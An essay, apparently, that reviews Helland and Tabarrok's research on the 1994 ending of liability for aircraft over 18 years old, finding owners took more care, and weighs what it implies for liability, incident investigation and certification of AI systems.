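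In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old. The industry recovered, according to the General Accounting Office's *General Aviation* (2001). The law also allowed economists to test whether people take more care when they can't sue. This is usually difficult because a change in liability also affects how companies design their products. But these planes already existed, so most of the response had to come from owners and pilots.

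Helland and Tabarrok found in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) that a plane was less likely to have an accident once its manufacturer was no longer liable. Tabarrok gave the reduction as about 13.6% in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

An earlier version of the study, Helland and Tabarrok (2008), followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft between 1982 and 2003. It compared changes in accident rates for planes above and below the age limit, after allowing for their model, age and year of construction, and estimated a fall of about 11%. The fall was almost the same for planes that reached the limit after 1994, and a test using an imaginary law dated 1987 found no such effect. This makes it less likely that something else that happens to planes at 18 years old caused the fall.

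Owners and pilots seem to have become more careful. They retired old planes sooner and flew them much less at night. Among planes in accidents that investigators blamed only on weather, those without liability cover were more likely to have had a recent inspection, and their crews were more likely to have worn seat belts and filed a flight plan.

The evidence about serious accidents is less clear. The 2008 version found a reduction only in minor accidents, and its estimate of a nearly 100% reduction was implausibly large. Tabarrok's summary of the final version also reports fewer major accidents that didn't involve mechanical failure. Helland and Tabarrok caution that the findings may not apply to other products, because aviation is heavily regulated and pilots have a lot of safety information.

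The study supports making companies that use AI agents responsible for part of the harm those agents cause, since the companies can limit what an agent may access. But it doesn't support ending developers' liability, because a developer can update or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, while an aircraft maker can do little about a plane it sold in 1975.

Published model weights are more like old planes, because the developer can't change the copies. But a developer that knew its liability would end soon would have less reason to make the model safe before publishing it. The 18-year limit weakens this incentive only slightly, because at a 10% discount rate, $1 of damages due 18 years after the sale counts for about 18 cents, compared with 91 cents for damages due after one year. A short time limit for AI would therefore remove much more of the incentive.

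### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Aviation officials have many small failures to learn from. The aircraft that Helland and Tabarrok studied had 1,778 accidents in 1993, 339 of them fatal. A similar record may build up for AI used in hacking, but probably not for AI used to help make pathogens. Regulators grounded the MAX only after two crashes, and learning from disasters in this way would be unacceptable if the first one could kill millions.

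The NTSB investigates crashes independently of the manufacturer and the FAA. It can't fine anyone, and victims can't use its accident reports as evidence in a damages lawsuit, so companies have less reason to fear its conclusions. After the AI incidents of 2026, much of the public evidence came from developers' reviews of their own records. A similar board for AI would need the power to preserve and read those records itself. Independent investigation may be one of the easier parts of aviation law to copy, because an agent's transcripts can show what it did step by step.

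Certification would be harder to copy. Boeing spent almost six years developing the MAX before the FAA approved it, while AI models change far faster. The FAA also had established engineering standards to apply, whereas AI lacks agreed tests for some dangers. Khan adds that most of the evaluation bodies OpenAI's rival proposal depends on don't exist yet. Amodei's proposal faces much the same problem. Until those bodies exist, an AI regulator could copy the FAA's power to stop dangerous products more easily than its ability to identify them.

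Aviation also benefits because the people who fly planes are at risk themselves. Pilots' associations lobbied for the 1994 law even though their members lost the right to sue, because they wanted manufacturers to stay in business. AI users, unlike pilots, often put strangers at risk instead of themselves. And even buyers with strong reasons to care about safety can't protect themselves against a danger they don't know about, as happened with the airlines that bought the MAX.
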